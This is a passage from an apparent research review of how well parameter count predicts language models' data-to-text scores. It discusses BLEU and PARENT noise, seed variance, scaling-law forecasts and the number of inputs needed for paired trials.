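In many of the contest's tasks, the requested response conflicts with a familiar one. The same conflict can arise in data-to-text generation when a table contains a surprising value that the model must copy faithfully. Resisting Correction, in which the model must repeat a sentence without fixing its errors, is closely similar. There is little evidence so far that this conflict makes larger models do worse at data-to-text generation. In Kochelka and colleagues' study, larger models nearly always scored higher even though most inputs contained altered facts.

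Scores that depend on wording or length are a more likely link. In Hakim's experiment, a length limit removed much of the small models' advantage, and ROUGE-L, used in the news study, can give copied text a higher score. BLEU has a similar weakness, which may help explain why T5's BLEU sometimes fell while human annotators found fewer errors.

Exceptions are also more common where extra size brings little improvement. The summarisation scores fell only after the first size step, and vision-language exceptions were about four times as common between neighbouring sizes as between the smallest and largest models. The fine-tuned data-to-text models are in a similar position because their size steps are modest and easy datasets such as E2E leave little room for improvement.

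The strongest vision-language exceptions are less relevant to data-to-text generation. They are concentrated in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception that often requires comparing several images. The rate of inverse cases was 14.4% on BLINK and 1.5% on a benchmark of questions about diagrams. Writing a sentence from a table doesn't require comparing images or picking the right answer from a fixed set that includes wrong ones.

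## How well parameter count predicts a score

A larger model can be truly better than its smaller sibling and still score lower in a particular comparison. The scores depend on which inputs happen to be in the test set and, for fine-tuned models, on how one training run turned out. Suppose the larger model's true gain is Δ, and measured differences vary around Δ with a standard deviation of s. If they follow a normal curve, the probability of a reversal is

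Φ(−Δ/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below z. With no true gain, the probability is 50%. When the true gain equals s, it is 16%.

### Reversals caused by the choice of test inputs

Priyanka and colleagues published intervals that give a rough value for s. They resampled the 1,862 test inputs of WebNLG17 a thousand times and recomputed BLEU each time. The resulting 95% intervals extend about one BLEU point (0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale) either side of each score. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.51 points per score. If two models' errors were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √2 times as large, or 0.72 points. A true gain of half a point would then look like a loss 24% of the time, and a gain of one point 8% of the time. On DART the intervals extend only about 0.65 points either way, so a half-point gain would look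 like a loss 14% of the time.

The errors are not really independent, because both models write texts for the same inputs. An unusually hard input lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out in the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference equals that of a single score, 0.51 here. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found roughly this relation on most of the tests examined, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Those tests all mark answers right or wrong, so the correlation could differ for BLEU.

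Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical pairs of models, an analysis that ignores the pairing needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach significance, while a paired analysis needs 8. Models that sample their answers at random get different results each time, so also averaging many answers to each problem reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging could have made Mahapatra and Garain's November 2024 scores, which came from nucleus sampling, more precise, but not their July scores, which came from beam search.

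### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning a model again gives a different score even on the same test set, because the order of the examples and some of the starting weights are random. If a model's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of t, the variance of the difference between two models grows by 2t²:

s² = s²(test inputs) + 2t²

The table shows how this changes the probability of a reversal. The correlation of 0.5 and the value of t in the last row are assumptions chosen for illustration.

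| Sources of variation | s, in BLEU points | True gain of 0.5 | True gain of 1 | True gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs, independent errors | 0.72 | 24% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Test inputs, correlation of 0.5 | 0.51 | 16% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| The same, plus training runs with t = 0.5 | 0.87 | 28% | 13% | 1% |

Even modest training variation outweighs the benefit of using the same inputs, and on some tasks the variation is large. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results from five random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) on two collections of language-understanding tasks. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, accuracy had a variance of 12.83, or a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. The most variable task had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Accuracy on these tasks is not comparable with BLEU, but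 the results show that a single fine-tuning run can be misleading.

Scores also vary between pretraining runs of the same size of model, though size usually matters more. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size is 2.2 to 2.6 times the one before, much like the steps in the data-to-text families. The larger models consistently scored higher, except on tasks so hard that every size scored close to chance.

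Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy. Developers usually release one run per size, so a model family could include one of these faulty runs. Runs that ended with similar accuracy agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, so two models with equal scores can succeed on different inputs.

Repeating pretraining is expensive, but the noise can also be estimated from a single run. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these runs also varied most between the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of a single run. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, accuracy ranged over 1.7 percentage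 points across the final 30 checkpoints. Someone who fine-tunes a model could save several late checkpoints and score each one, although this only approximates the variation between separate runs.

Retraining on a fixed test set doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of inputs. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answered a given question the same way, another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking, since the number correct varies by about five from one set to the next.

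These estimates can be checked against Mahapatra and Garain's BLEU scores, which rise by an average of 0.97 points across 35 size steps. If every step had a true gain of that size and s were 0.72, about three reversals would be expected, but there are eight. Eight would be typical if s were about 1.3, which is close to the measured changes' standard deviation of about 1.4.

If the other test sets are about as noisy as WebNLG17, the choice of inputs accounts for no more than about a quarter of the variance in these changes. The rest must come from training runs and from true gains that differ between families and datasets, but one score per model is not enough to separate the two. Chance is therefore a good explanation for the smallest falls but a weaker one for OPT's fall of 2.2 points on E2E. With no true gain and an s of 0.87, a score would fall that far in a single step about 0.6% of the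 time. However, this is the largest fall among 35 steps, and if none of them had a true gain, at least one fall that large would occur about 18% of the time.

### What rank order and t-tests can show

If three models of different sizes are equally good, their scores can fall in six orders, and only one of those has the score rising with each increase in size. Among ten such series, between one and two on average would therefore rise throughout by luck. In the BLEU table, four of the ten OPT and BLOOM series rise throughout. Luck would produce four or more about 7% of the time, so the order of the scores in these series is only weak evidence that size helps.

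Comparing the largest and smallest models in all five families gives stronger evidence. The largest has the higher BLEU in 20 of 25 series. If the models were equally good and the series were independent, a count at least that high would occur about 0.2% of the time. The true figure is higher because DART reuses data from WebNLG and E2E, so the series are not fully independent. Even so, size very probably has a real effect on average.

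Mahapatra and Garain tested individual differences between models with Welch's t-test, using six samples per model. If both models' samples have the same standard deviation, the difference between their averages must be about 1.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. A true difference must be about 1.8 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With six samples per model, the test can confirm a large gain but will often miss a small one, so a non-significant result does not show that two sizes are equally good.

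The meaning of a significant result depends on what the samples were. If they were six training runs per model, the test would show whether a gain is likely to recur after retraining, but only on the same test inputs. If they were six parts of the test set, it would show whether the gain is likely to hold on new inputs, but only for those trained models. In that case a paired test would have been better, because Welch's test doesn't account for both models being scored on the same parts. Running each trained model six times on the same inputs would have been useless, because beam search would have produced six identical scores.

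Significance doesn't establish the cause of a difference either. If a learning rate suits the smaller model, that model could score significantly higher over six training runs but lose its lead when each model uses its own best rate. Some significant differences may also be due to chance, because comparing every model with the best in its family takes 35 tests per metric. About two of those would come out significant even if no models differed.

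### Forecasting the largest model from two smaller ones

OPT and BLOOM each have three sizes, so their smaller two models can be used to forecast the largest. The simplest method draws a straight line through the two smaller models' scores, with the logarithm of parameter count on the horizontal axis. If the sizes are x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the scores are y₁, y₂ and y₃, the forecast is

y₃ = y₂ + r(y₂ − y₁), with r = log(x₃/x₂) / log(x₂/x₁)

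For OPT, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, r is 0.73, and for BLOOM it is 0.84. On WebNLG, OPT's BLEU rises from 0.521 at 2.7 billion parameters to 0.538 at 6.7 billion, so the forecast for 13 billion is 0.538 + 0.73 × 0.017 = 0.550, close to the actual score of 0.549. The last column below shows the error from assuming that the largest model scores the same as the middle one.

| Series | Forecast from the line | Actual BLEU | Error of the line | Error of assuming no change |
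|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, E2E | 0.383 | 0.347 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| OPT, ViGGO | 0.274 | 0.269 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| OPT, WikiTableText | 0.430 | 0.412 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| OPT, DART | 0.453 | 0.463 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| OPT, WebNLG | 0.550 | 0.549 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| BLOOM, E2E | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| BLOOM, ViGGO | 0.264 | 0.274 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| BLOOM, WikiTableText | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
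| BLOOM, DART | 0.454 | 0.444 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| BLOOM, WebNLG | 0.544 | 0.530 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Average | | | 0.015 | 0.012 |

In seven of the ten series, the line is less accurate than assuming no change. It gets the direction of the last step right in only four. On WikiTableText, BLOOM's score drops at the middle size, so the line continues downward, but the largest model has the family's best score.

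Ten series are too few to show that assuming no change is the better method. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still do better on at least seven of ten series about a third of the time. The series also come from only two model families, both released in 2022, and all use the same metric. The test does show that two sizes are a poor basis for a forecast, since the line's average error is larger than the average gain from one size to the next.

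Much of the problem is that a line through two points treats any error in their scores as part of the trend and extends it. Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. Even if the true trend is straight, the line's forecast for OPT will typically miss by 2.1σ, compared with 1.4σ from noise if one assumes no change. The line forecasts better only if the true gain at the last step is more than about 1.6σ. If σ is 0.7 points, that threshold is 1.1 points, but the measured gain at the last step averages only 0.4. That small gain also fits Mahapatra and colleagues' finding that factual errors level off near 4 billion parameters.

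Using more models and training them more carefully improves forecasts but does not remove this problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* trained models from scratch, fitted curves to those with 4 to 34 million parameters, and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million. How well the curves worked depended mostly on how thoroughly the researchers tuned the settings. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations a law appeared, and with 256 it accurately forecast the larger models' results.

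Small models were also the most sensitive to their settings. The share of setting combinations that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning is therefore likely to lower small models' results the most, which would make the trend look steeper than it is.

Even the well-tuned curves were unreliable far beyond the data. Independent estimates agreed near the sizes used to fit them but diverged farther out, mainly because they implied different values for the floor that loss approaches. For example, the same training runs can support opposite forecasts about two network designs, called pre-norm and post-norm. If each design has its own floor, the curves predict that post-norm will overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested, but if both have the same floor, pre-norm stays ahead.

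### Choosing a sibling, forecasting a score and ranking families

Parameter count is a fairly good guide when choosing between two models in one family. The larger model has the higher BLEU in 26 of 35 steps between sizes, and larger models also tend to score higher in the Pythia runs with different seeds. However, the expected gain is only about one BLEU point, which a user has to weigh against the cost of running a model two or three times as large. Parameter count is most useful when the two models differ greatly in size, because a large true gain is unlikely to be measured as a loss.

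Predicting an actual score is harder, and accuracy varies greatly between tasks. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They first predicted the loss on the correct answers from the parameter count and the amount of training text, then converted that loss into a task score with an S-shaped curve. The prediction was off by 1.4% of the true score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, by 9.7% on ARC Challenge and by 38.6% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. In a related test over 30 tasks with a larger set of small models, predictions tended to be worse on tasks where the target model's score fluctuated more between checkpoints (a correlation of 0.65).

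By the same measure, the two-point line for OPT and BLOOM has an average error of about 4%. Assuming that the score doesn't change from one size to the next gives a smaller error, about 3%, because neighbouring sizes in these families score so similarly. A percentage error is therefore informative only when compared with the error of a simple rule like this one.

Size is least reliable for ranking models from different families. Across Mahapatra and Garain's twelve models, the correlation between BLEU and the logarithm of size ranges from −0.34 on E2E to 0.70 on WebNLG. With only twelve models, just the WebNLG correlation is statistically significant. The small and large families also differ in training method.

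*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) found no significant association between parameter count and score among current models. It tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature, and experts graded the answers. Only 14 of the models have published sizes, which range from about 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. With so few models, only a correlation above about 0.53 would be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate association.

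Their comparison of models with the same number of parameters is more convincing. Two of the 17 models were base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained further to follow instructions. These two showed almost none of the skills the benchmark tests, while versions with the same parameter count and further training did far better, a difference that parameter count cannot predict.

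### Pretraining loss and results on related tasks

Pretraining loss depends on the quality and amount of training as well as model size, so it should predict scores better than parameter count does. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if their sizes and designs differ. In its own check on several simple tasks, pre-norm and post-norm models followed the same trend.

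This relation doesn't hold when models are trained on different text, as models from different families usually are. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, and tested on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Either collection could look better at a given loss, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on C4 or on computer code. They also found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39% of tasks, so even a well-measured loss may not give a usable forecast.

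A more specific measure is the loss on the task's answers. Heineman and colleagues calculated this loss in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For example, "In Austria, the language is Austrian German" is 43 bytes long. If a model gives the sentence a probability of 2⁻²⁰, the result is 20/43, or 0.47 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models with different vocabularies, which may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

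Heineman and colleagues used this measure on 150-million-parameter models to predict which of two training datasets would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. Averaged over 30 tasks, their predictions were right 83.7% of the time with bits per byte and 77.0% with the usual scores. On a set of mathematics problems too hard for the small models, they were right 90% of the time with bits per byte and 51% with the usual scores. Bits per byte also improved forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model on 73% of the benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading test, it raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

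None of these studies measured the probability that each model gives to the human reference texts in data-to-text generation, though this would be easy and wouldn't require generating any text. The measurement would exclude the effects of decoding, which is an advantage but also a weakness, because users receive decoded text. It would also give a better score to models that predict the annotators' habits, including facts that they added without support in the data.

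You can predict a model's BLEU score from its parameter count or from its results on a similar dataset. The table compares these two predictors across Mahapatra and Garain's twelve models, using correlations calculated from the models' scores.

| Dataset to predict | Correlation with log size | Correlation with BLEU on WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| WikiTableText | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| ViGGO | −0.26 | 0.25 |
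| E2E | −0.34 | 0.01 |

A model's WebNLG score predicts its DART and WikiTableText scores better than its parameter count does, though with twelve models the differences could be due to chance, and DART contains WebNLG data. The WebNLG score does not help predict the E2E score at all. A score on one data-to-text task therefore helps predict the score on another only if the two tasks are closely related.

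WebNLG scores seem less useful for choosing a model size within a family than for choosing between families. The correlation between a family's gain on WebNLG and its gain on DART is only 0.18 over the seven size steps. WebNLG scores may show that Llama 2 suits this kind of data better than BART does, but they are little help in predicting how much a larger Llama 2 would gain on another dataset.

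### A paired trial on the user's own data

The most direct evidence comes from running both models on a sample of the inputs a user actually has. For each input, the user subtracts one model's score from the other's. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error of the average difference as the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of inputs. Setting a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ gives

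n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the normal-curve values for those two requirements. With 100 inputs, a trial can detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, which matches the figure in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents.

PARENT is a convenient example because it gives each output its own score. Priyanka and colleagues report a margin of 0.009 for T5-large's average PARENT score over 1,862 inputs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.20 between inputs. The number of inputs a trial needs then depends on how closely the two models' scores move together:

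| Difference in PARENT | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,300 | 3,100 | 1,250 |
| 0.02 | 1,570 | 780 | 310 |
| 0.05 | 250 | 125 | 50 |

In the July 2024 study, the average PARENT gain between neighbouring sizes was 0.012. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a gain that small would take about 2,200 inputs. This roughly agrees with Miller (2024). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a difference of 0.03 on a test of language models. A pilot of 50 to 100 inputs can give a better estimate of σ before a full trial. BLEU is not an average of per-input scores, so a user would instead resample the inputs many times, compute both models' BLEU on each sample and look at the spread of the differences.

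Counting factual errors may be more useful than any similarity score, but it requires checking more inputs than researchers usually do. In a human annotation of 110 graphs, Priyanka and colleagues found no significant difference between T5-large and Nemotron in the number of unfaithful outputs. The counts and the p-value imply that only T5-large's output was unfaithful on 12 graphs and only Nemotron's on 7. If those rates are typical, a trial would need about 650 graphs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Larger differences take far fewer graphs to detect, and the same 110 were enough to show that T5-large leaves out triples more often than Nemotron.

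Comparing more than two models also raises the number of inputs needed, because each extra comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. Testing all three pairs in a family of three sizes takes about a third more inputs under a standard correction. *Plausible but Not Valid* compares 37 models in all 666 possible pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons raises the smallest difference it can detect with 100 inputs from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after the correction would take nearly three times as many inputs.

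Trials of a prompted model can reuse the same weights, so testing more inputs and generating more outputs for each one reduces the uncertainty in its score. Fine-tuned models also vary between training runs, and more inputs cannot reduce that variation. If it has a standard deviation of half a BLEU point, a larger model that is better by one point on average would still score lower than the smaller one 8% of the time, even on an unlimited test set. Training each size three times and comparing the averages would lower that to under 1%.
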